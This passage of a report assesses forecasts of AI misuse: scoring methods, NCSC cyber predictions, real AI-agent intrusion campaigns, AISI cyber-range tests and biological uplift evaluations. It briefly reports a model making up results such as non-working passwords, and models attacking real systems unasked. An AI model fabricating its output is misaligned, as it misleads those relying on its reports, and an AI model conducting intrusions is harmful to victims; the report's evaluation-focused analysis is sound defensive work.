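Lead time should be scored too, since a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. The average depends on how late warnings are counted. Suppose a unit gives eight months' notice of one attack and four months' notice of another, and warns of two more only after they have begun. Its average lead time is six months if it leaves out the late warnings and three months if it counts them as zero. Official tornado figures used the second method for years. Brooks and Correia found that the apparent growth in average lead time came from forecasters warning about more tornadoes,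 not from giving more notice of each one. A unit should therefore publish both the share of attacks it warned about in advance and the average notice for those attacks.

Another test is whether the unit forecasts better than a trend line, which anyone can draw by plotting public test scores for AI models and extending the line. If the unit's Brier score is 0.15 and the trend line's is 0.20, the unit has reduced the error by 25% (1 − 0.15/0.20). If the scores are equal, the unit's forecasts were no better than an outsider could have made from the public scores, however impressive its attacks were. Beating a trend line is hard. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that political experts in Tetlock's earlier research often struggled to beat simple statistical models.

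A warning can look wrong afterwards because the action it prompted prevented the event. Such self-defeating warnings need to be scored differently. The warning that led Israel to mobilise in May 1973 may have been one.

A unit can prepare for this by making conditional forecasts. Suppose it finds that a model can exploit a flaw in a popular product. It might forecast a 60% chance that criminals will use the flaw within six months if the maker does nothing, and a 10% chance if the maker releases a fix within a month. The maker releases the fix in time, and no attack follows. The judge scores the 10% forecast, because its condition came true, and gives it 0.01. Someone who remembered only the 60% forecast would give it 0.36 and call the warning a false alarm.

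But the 60% forecast remains untested, so a unit could exaggerate it whenever it expected people to act. The judge can partly check the forecast when some recipients ignore the warning. If 700 of 1,000 companies install the fix, the judge can find out how often criminals attacked the other 300. This comparison is imperfect because companies that ignore warnings may be smaller or have less worth stealing.

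In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. It gave no probability for the case in which defences improved. PHIA, which sets British standards for analysts, comes close to asking for one when it says that they should understand how incorrect assumptions would affect an assessment.

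### How accurate professional forecasters are

The best evidence on real intelligence forecasts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It covers reports from March 2005 to December 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa. The analysts put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts but removed the numbers from the finished reports. Two outside experts then worked out what had happened.

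Of 1,943 forecasts with numbers, about 20% were too vague for the experts to give a clear verdict. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 remained. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these, and their Brier score was 0.074. The score stayed below 0.1 when the researchers included the vague forecasts and, separately, those with no number.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. The researchers could reduce the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%. They warned other organisations not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013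 could be coded. It again found that the forecasts were good but underconfident, and found no support for the idea that they were good mainly because the topics were easy.

An offensive unit could easily copy the Canadian method, since it needs only private numbers and an outside judge, but it should not expect the same accuracy. The variance in the Canadian outcomes implies that the events happened about 40% or about 60% of the time, far more often than rare catastrophes do. Most of the forecasts also covered a year or less. And the analysts only described events, whereas an AI company can change what happens by fixing a flaw or holding back a model. Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgements in the reports and are the kind a unit would need most.

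IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran the largest tests of forecasting methods as competitions from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams recruited volunteers to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. In the first two years, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that this method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

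The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). About 45 minutes of training improved accuracy for the rest of the year, and teams did better than individuals. The top 2% of forecasters from the first year worked together in the second and remained far ahead of everyone else, so their success was not just luck.

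These results suggest some cheap improvements. A unit could train its staff in probability, keep individual scores and give more weight to its best forecasters. It could also ask outside forecasters the same questions to find out how much its access to the model adds to its accuracy.

Early warning is harder than forecasting in the competitions, though. The questions there stayed open for only 102 days on average, and forecasts became much more accurate as the deadline approached. On questions open for at least a month, the best forecasters' score fell from 0.125 in the first week to 0.035 in the last. Untrained people working alone scored 0.23 in the first week of second-year questions, close to the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. A warning is most useful early, when forecasts are least accurate. Slow feedback also makes it hard for forecasters to learn,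 and a unit forecasting misuse several years ahead would get very little feedback.

A well-known claim from this research, as Mellers and colleagues put it, is that talented amateurs did 30% better than professional analysts who had secret information. The professionals used a prediction market, in which people trade on what they think will happen, and the amateurs used a different method, so the gap may partly reflect the method. It is also unclear whether the market was better than ordinary intelligence reports. In *Too Soon to Tell*, Mandel (2019) disputes the evidence that it was, which relied on five analysts reading the reports and guessing what probabilities the writers had in mind.

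Officials made little use of the forecasts, even though they scored well. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the agencies' own prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts, but that by one insider's estimate only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it. Its funding ended in 2020. Of the 25 people interviewed for the paper, all familiar with these projects, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics and 56% mentioned a lack of interest in probabilities.

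Offensive units forecast technology, and the evidence on the accuracy of technology forecasts is more mixed. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, about what military technology would be like in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for entirely right, and the average was 0.76. The average was 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles.

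The grading was generous, so this result is less encouraging for people who forecast AI than it looks. A prediction counted as entirely right if the technology was ready by 2020 in any advanced country, even if no army used it. The researchers removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", so there were no probabilities to score. They also could not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict. Fye and coworkers, whose study the researchers cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead came true. Fye's team required the event to happen close to the predicted year, which probably explains part of the difference.

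Grading forecasts on a technology's readiness suits an offensive unit, which tests readiness, but a warning of misuse must also cover whether anyone will use the technology. The forecasts about information technologies may have succeeded largely because trends were steady. An earlier study found that forecasts made in 1967 about computers and communications were about 80% correct, and suggested that falling costs and rising capabilities were already obvious. Simply extending those trends might have produced equally accurate forecasts. Kott and Perconti also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so their result is not evidence that anyone can forecast biological misuse.

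### A scorecard for offensive units

A unit could publish an entry like the hypothetical one below for each warning and file any dangerous details privately with the judge.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of warning | 1 January 2027 |
| Event | Criminals use AI agents to break into at least ten companies in one campaign, with no person directing each break-in |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
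| Judge | An outside panel relying on reports by government cyber agencies |
| Probability if nobody acts | 60% (likely), moderate confidence |
| Probability if AI companies add a specified safeguard by March | 30% (unlikely), low confidence |
| Trend-line forecast if nobody acts | 40% |
| Intermediate event | 80% chance that a freely available model passes the unit's own test by 30 June |
| Result | Left blank until the judge decides |

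If nobody adds the safeguard and the first such campaign begins on 1 October, the unit scores 0.16, the trend line scores 0.36, and the lead time is nine months. If the companies add it in time, the judge scores the 30% forecast and records the 60% forecast as untested.

Each year, the unit would publish its average Brier score next to the trend line's, its calibration at each level of probability, and its hits, misses, false alarms and late warnings. The judge should compile the list of misses from an independent record of serious attacks, because a unit that chose its own questions could otherwise avoid recording misses by not asking about the attacks it failed to foresee.

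## Cyber attacks: what was forecast and what happened

AI misuse forecasts are easiest to score for hacking, because attacks are common and the NCSC has published dated predictions about AI's effect on them since January 2024. Offensive units were testing models over the same period, so we can compare what they and the NCSC anticipated.

### What the NCSC forecast

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It thought more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

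The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack. Reconnaissance means researching a target, and social engineering means tricking people into giving access. Lateral movement means spreading from the first computer an attacker controls to others on the same network, and exfiltration means copying data out. On the NCSC's scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

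| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malicious software and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
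| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's estimates for the technical stages were low because it expected finding flaws and moving through networks to keep depending on human expertise. It thought sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to be limited to groups with good training data, skilled staff and money. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and warned that one could change the outlook for malicious software and zero-days.

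In its May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected skilled attackers to automate parts of an attack but still have to supervise it, and it considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. AI was highly likely to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. The most significant development would highly likely be AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws, and AI would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed updates. The NCSC also said that "technical surprise is likely."

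### What attackers did

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its models. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a data-theft and extortion operation against at least 17 organisations.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The AI looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and moved through victims' networks, mostly with standard security-testing tools. It also made up some results, such as passwords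 that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. Outsiders cannot verify the 80–90% figure because only Anthropic has the records.

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned. The sample can show how people misuse a model but not how common misuse is, because it contains only users the company caught.

The NCSC's incident counts showed little sign of a surge before autumn 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *NCSC annual review* that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to the end of August, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. The previous year's review counted 204 nationally significant incidents among 429 that needed support. Serious incidents therefore seem to have fallen, unless the NCSC changed how it classifies them. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing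 and the misuse of valid accounts.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using ready-made software that directs AI agents against a target, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents were faster and cheaper than people working without such tools, searched more thoroughly and learned instantly from their failures. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

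The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC says this kind of software was originally designed for red teaming. That partly supports the objection that red teams help create the attacks they warn about, although Martin does not connect the tools with the units that test frontier models.

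### What the offensive units found

Anthropic's March 2025 results, described earlier, came about five months before it first reported an AI agent attacking real organisations. Its best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given five attempts at each problem in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and solved about a third of them. A year earlier, the company's best model had solved about 5%. The newer model still struggled to navigate a network without the purpose-built tools from the Carnegie Mellon experiment. Anthropic had identified the right skill, and its conclusion that its models did not yet substantially raise national security risks was reasonable for the models it had tested, but that conclusion was soon out of date.

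Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the progress of many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a task typically requiring more than ten years of human experience.

AISI also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. The newer figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past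 earlier projections* adds that this figure refers to tasks models complete 80% of the time within a fixed limit on how much text they can process.

The revision makes a large difference to a forecast. In a year, a one-hour time horizon grows to 2.8 hours if it doubles every 8 months (2^(12/8)) and to 5.9 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. A defender who planned around the first estimate would have expected less than half as much progress.

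Outsiders had already suggested the faster rate. In July 2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, applied a method from the research group METR to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. That is closer to AISI's February 2026 estimate than AISI's own November 2025 figure was. The firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals, later found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Access to unreleased models does not seem to have given AISI an advantage in estimating the speed of progress.

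Estimates of how fast models are improving agree better than estimates of how capable they are. The research note found that the best models of mid-2025 could do six-minute tasks half the time. Lyptus estimated that two later models could do tasks of about three hours, 30 times as long, at the same success rate. At a doubling time of five months, that increase would take about two years, but the newer models arrived within a year. The two studies used different tasks, so it doesn't make sense to plot their levels on the same graph.

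### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was holding back. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster of the institute's two trends. AISI did not know whether this was the start of a new trend.

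Other groups disagreed about how surprising the model was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, considered the model on trend.

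The choice of trend line can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose a model comes out 16 months after the end of 2024 and lies on the 4.7-month trend. Time horizons will have doubled 3.4 times by then (16/4.7). At one doubling every 8 months, the same progress would have taken 27 months, so the model would look 11 months ahead of the slower trend. This can't fully explain AISI's results, because Mythos Preview exceeded both of AISI's trends.

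The dispute matters because an offensive unit is most useful when a model departs from the trend. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, a defender relying on the trend line would have been that much too late, and only a test could have revealed that the model was ahead.

The jump in exploitation was probably real, but probably not unique to Anthropic, since another company's model exceeded the same trends at about the same time. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, also argued against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough. It cited OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and progress reported by a Chinese security company, and predicted that similar capabilities would spread.

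### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder practice networks, known as cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the most sensitive part of the network without human help. The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is strong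 evidence that it can do this reliably, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

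The result surprised the test's designers. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had underestimated the models even though it had the government's best public data on them.

The test also gave none of the gradual warning that Shevlane and colleagues hoped for. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100% between models that OpenAI released within about four months of each other. If an institute takes five months to build a range and models solve it on first use, the institute has very little time to use it for forecasting.

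The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff watching or responding. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A misconfiguration also gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. The range did not include the cloud services that most real companies use, so the results may not carry over to those companies. But Zorz notes that better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the models' results.

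### Grading the forecasts

The grades below use public evidence up to early December 2026. "Right so far" means that the forecast's deadline has not passed.

| Forecast | NCSC's term | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024: advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Right | No publicly known case |
| January 2024: little help with lateral movement for two years | None | Wrong | An AI agent moved through victims' networks in 2025 |
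| January 2024: no breakthrough in transformative AI for two years | Assumption | Too vague | No test of what counts as a breakthrough |
| May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Open | Models have done it in a test, but there is no confirmed real case |
| May 2025: AI improves existing techniques and does not create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Right so far | Attackers in autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses |
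| May 2025: finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant development | Highly likely | Right so far | The largest measured jump was in exploitation |
| May 2025: more attacks on systems without updates | Almost certain | Right so far | AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses rose from September 2026 |
| May 2025: technical surprise | Likely | Too vague | No event or deadline |

The forecast about advanced uses is probably right, since AISI found that models still failed most apprentice-level tasks in early 2024. But a state that had found a sophisticated use for AI would have kept it secret, and the NCSC did not define "advanced".

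The forecast about lateral movement was correct for most of its two years. But about four months before the period ended, a state-backed group handed much of this work to an AI in the espionage campaign. A lenient judge might still call the forecast too vague to assess, because it gave no measure for "minimal". Six months before the campaign, Anthropic's experiment on practice networks had suggested that the estimate was out of date. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment listed the ways attackers were using AI but did not mention lateral movement. The lateral movement forecast is the clearest case in which an offensive unit's test could have improved a written forecast.

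The NCSC's assumption about a breakthrough is impossible to grade fairly because people would disagree about whether reasoning models were a breakthrough or steady progress. These models arrived in late 2024, within the period the assumption covered, and AISI dates its faster trend from their arrival. The NCSC did identify the right consequence, because AI has since become much better at exploiting flaws.

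Whether the forecast about full automation was right depends on what the NCSC meant by "development". If it meant that someone would show such an attack was possible, Zero Energy nearly disproves the forecast, although a critic could say that an attack on a network with no defenders isn't advanced. If it meant that criminals or states would carry one out, there is no confirmed case. People still made the important decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign, and the NCSC has not said how closely people supervised the agents used in autumn 2026. On this second reading, the forecast will probably hold if it expires at the start of 2027, which is less than a month away. It is in serious doubt if it runs to the end of 2027.

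The grade for the forecast about existing techniques relies heavily on evidence from the NCSC, which made the forecast, so an outside judge would be better. The forecast may also prove wrong before its deadline, because the models in AISI's test devised new techniques when they got stuck, and attackers could eventually use models that do the same.

The forecast about software flaws has some independent support. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Burrows, 2026) reports that governments and companies were hurrying to install security updates in late October 2026, after people using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on. This was a discovery, not an attack, but the flaws could in theory have let an attacker control a web server without a password.

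The forecast that "technical surprise is likely" can hardly turn out wrong, because something will always surprise someone. It was honest advice about uncertainty, and AISI's experience in December fits it well, but it could not help a defender decide what to prepare for.

Four of the forecasts have both a probability and a favourable grade. Their average Brier score is an excellent 0.03, using the midpoint of each range on the probability yardstick. The average for all five will be 0.05 if the forecast about automation also turns out right, and 0.13 if it turns out wrong. Five forecasts are far too few to establish skill, and most of these were for an existing trend to continue.

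The NCSC was better at predicting how attackers would behave than how quickly models would improve. It correctly expected most attackers to rely on commercial and open models and to keep using familiar methods. Its 2024 view that training data and expertise would restrict sophisticated uses now looks wrong, since general-purpose models did original security research in AISI's test. It had, however, allowed a realistic possibility that these barriers would matter less as better models spread. The offensive units measured capability more precisely, but their scores didn't show that the first big wave of attacks would come from cheap agents looking for old mistakes.

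### New forecasts to 2028

In autumn 2026 the NCSC published another assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers current trends and projections to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November, contains forecasts for the same period. According to Constantin, the agency considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to achieve their geopolitical goals.

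The ransomware forecast is easier to score than the one about full automation, because it names a type of attack and a type of target. Anyone scoring it would still need to know whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year, whether attacks outside Britain count, and how large a role AI must play for malicious software to count as "AI-powered". The last question may be the hardest, because it is often difficult to tell from the outside which tools an attacker used, even when governments name the attacker. Britain and the EU, for example, blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

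The forecast is also less bold than it sounds, because attacks on infrastructure are common. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% had links to states. That leaves about 50 a year without suspected state links, or 100 in two years. If each had only a 2% chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered software, the chance of at least one in two years would be 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), which is within the range for "highly likely". A forecast of the number of such attacks would be more informative for defenders.

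ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026) reports that when the review came out, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said Britain faced a real prospect of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the yardstick. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The rise had therefore begun before Horne's warning, though it could still become unprecedented, as he warned.

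On 1 December, the NCSC responded to AISI's test results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026), the agency considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. But it also warned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

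The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards. This wording covers too wide a range of probabilities to score, and is less precise than the agency's usual practice. The December statement does not contradict the November review, because the review mostly described how attackers behave, while the statement was about what models can do.

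In the statement's most useful forecast, the NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level of hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail frontier models by four to six months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so with that lag an equivalent open model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027. Defenders would have more time if the lag were 6 to 12 months, as Fabian estimated in August. AISI could measure the lag by running each new open model on Zero Energy.

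### How much lead time the warnings gave

The table pairs demonstrations and warnings with the first publicly known use of each capability. It leaves out incidents in which a model attacked real systems without being asked to, because those are safety failures rather than misuse.

| Capability | Demonstration | Warning | First known use | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent does much of a network intrusion under human direction | March 2025, practice networks | May 2025, NCSC forecast of partly automated attacks | August 2025, extortion operation (date disclosed) | At most 3 months |
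| AI agent does most of the work in a state espionage campaign | March 2025, practice networks | May 2025, same forecast | September 2025 (date detected) | At most 4 months |
| Widespread AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses | None needed | May 2025, NCSC forecast of more such attacks | September 2026 | About 16 months |
| Unaided attack on a weakly defended company network | April 2026, Mythos Preview | April 2026, AISI results | Unconfirmed; perhaps September 2026 | 5 months if the autumn attacks count |
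| Unaided attack on a hardened company network | November 2026, Zero Energy | December 2026, AISI and NCSC statements | None known | Cannot be calculated yet |

The least precise warning gave the longest lead time. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that attacks on systems without updates would increase by 2027, which gave defenders plenty of time but no particular month to prepare for. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued a joint warning about the "coming months" on 22 June 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), but this gave less than three months' notice.

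It may also be possible to predict attacks with open models from tests of frontier models. If open models trail the frontier by four to six months, those available in September 2026 were about as capable as the frontier models of March to May, when AISI tested Mythos Preview. Attacks rose at about the time one would expect from this lag. This may be a coincidence, because the NCSC found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses that did not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. Better software for running agents and lower prices could explain the rise just as well.

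All the lead times in the table are upper limits, because the first known use of a capability is rarely the first use. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, but the attackers had started before then. If another group had done the same thing unnoticed in April, the NCSC's warning would have come a month late instead of four months early. Other defenders learned of the campaign only in November, about two months after Anthropic did.

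The choice of rows introduces another bias, because it is easy to start from an attack and find an earlier demonstration that resembles it. A fair record would also include demonstrations that no attacker has copied, but nobody has published a full list of these.

An AI company can observe only its own users. Anthropic noticed the Chinese group because it used Claude. If the same people had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen their prompts, and investigators would have had to work out AI's role from traces in the victims' networks. As more attackers move to open models, the companies' reports will cover a shrinking share of misuse.

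The evidence from victims is skewed too. The NCSC could identify many of the autumn 2026 attacks because the tools tried so many things that they were easy to detect. It has warned that future tools may be stealthier. An intelligence service that already uses an agent slowly and quietly might not appear in anyone's figures.

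## Biological weapons: warning of an event that has not been observed

Biological weapons, unlike hacking, provide almost no record for checking whether warnings are accurate. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-assisted biological attack that caused mass casualties. Researchers therefore test warnings on earlier steps, such as whether people with an AI model write better attack plans or do better in a laboratory than people without one.

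### The Soviet programme and the American replicas

Western governments have misjudged biological weapons before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans them, then secretly built the largest programme in history. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Western intelligence agencies became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and some American scientists believed them. The agencies learned the programme's scale only from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy director, reached the United States in 1992.

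Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. According to Alibek, some scientists learned the programme's real purpose only after being promoted to an inner circle.

An offensive unit would not have solved this problem. It could have shown that such weapons were feasible, but the United States already knew that from its own programme, which ran until 1969. Only people who had worked inside the hidden Soviet organisation could say whether the Soviet Union was making these weapons.

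In the late 1990s, American agencies began copying small parts of the biological weapons programs that other countries or terrorists might have. The New York Times revealed three of these projects in September 2001. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a replica of a Soviet bomblet, with no dangerous agent in it, to learn how well the design worked. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether a small group could set up a production plant with ordinary commercial equipment without attracting attention. The team succeeded, making only harmless stand-ins. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine protected against it.

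Bacchus produced a working plant, which, like the result of the Nth Country Experiment, was hard to argue with. But the projects started a dispute about whether they were lawful. The convention lets countries keep small amounts of dangerous agents for protective purposes, but its ban on delivery devices, which covers equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", has no such exception. Critics thought a replica bomblet broke this ban, and some officials in the Clinton administration had worried that it did. The government answered that a device built to study a threat has no hostile purpose. Critics also complained that the government had left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members of the convention are supposed to make.

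Both sides had reasonable arguments, and the treaty's wording doesn't resolve the dispute. In practice, a foreign government could hardly have distinguished these projects from the start of an offensive programme. A company testing an AI model avoids most of this problem, because it can study what people know and plan without building anything.

### Planning exercises and the virology test

The first well-known exercise of this kind, now dated, was a red-team study at RAND, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen groups of three people played attackers and wrote plans, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. The plans did not differ significantly in quality. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the result as p = 0.64, which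 means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big 64% of the time.

RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students that also found only small gains, which could have been due to chance. Walsh (2024) warned readers not to treat either result as conclusive. RAND's study had 15 groups, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the models it tested were soon out of date.

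Developers have since relied heavily on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio about what to do when laboratory experiments go wrong. Virologists usually learn this through practice, so the answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best models scored about 52%.

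The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one developer's results, says the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Of the test's 279 questions, 172 need images, so a developer that tests a model only on text uses just 107. Scores from different developers may therefore not be comparable.

Ho and Berg point out that a low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous. When a red team attacks a network, by contrast, success proves more than failure does. A model that can't answer questions about failed experiments probably can't help a novice fix one, provided the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A model that answers them well may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Once models outscored the experts, the test could no longer rule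 out danger.

Anthropic therefore ran trials with people. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the control group. The difference was clearer than in the small study Anthropic had reported in March 2025. But Anthropic did not say how many people took part, so outsiders can't judge how much of the difference was due to chance.

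They can't easily judge the grading either. Ho and Berg note that the control group averaged 25% and that Anthropic set its bar for significant additional risk at five times the control group's performance. Taken literally, that bar is a score of 125%. The company may have used a scale that allows this, but it hadn't published the scale or the grading rules.

### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls that make the model harder to steal. Anthropic released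 the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under its lower standard.

Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. Its policy requires them if a model reaches the capability threshold or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic therefore needed a convincing null result to avoid applying the safeguards, and its biology tests no longer provided one.

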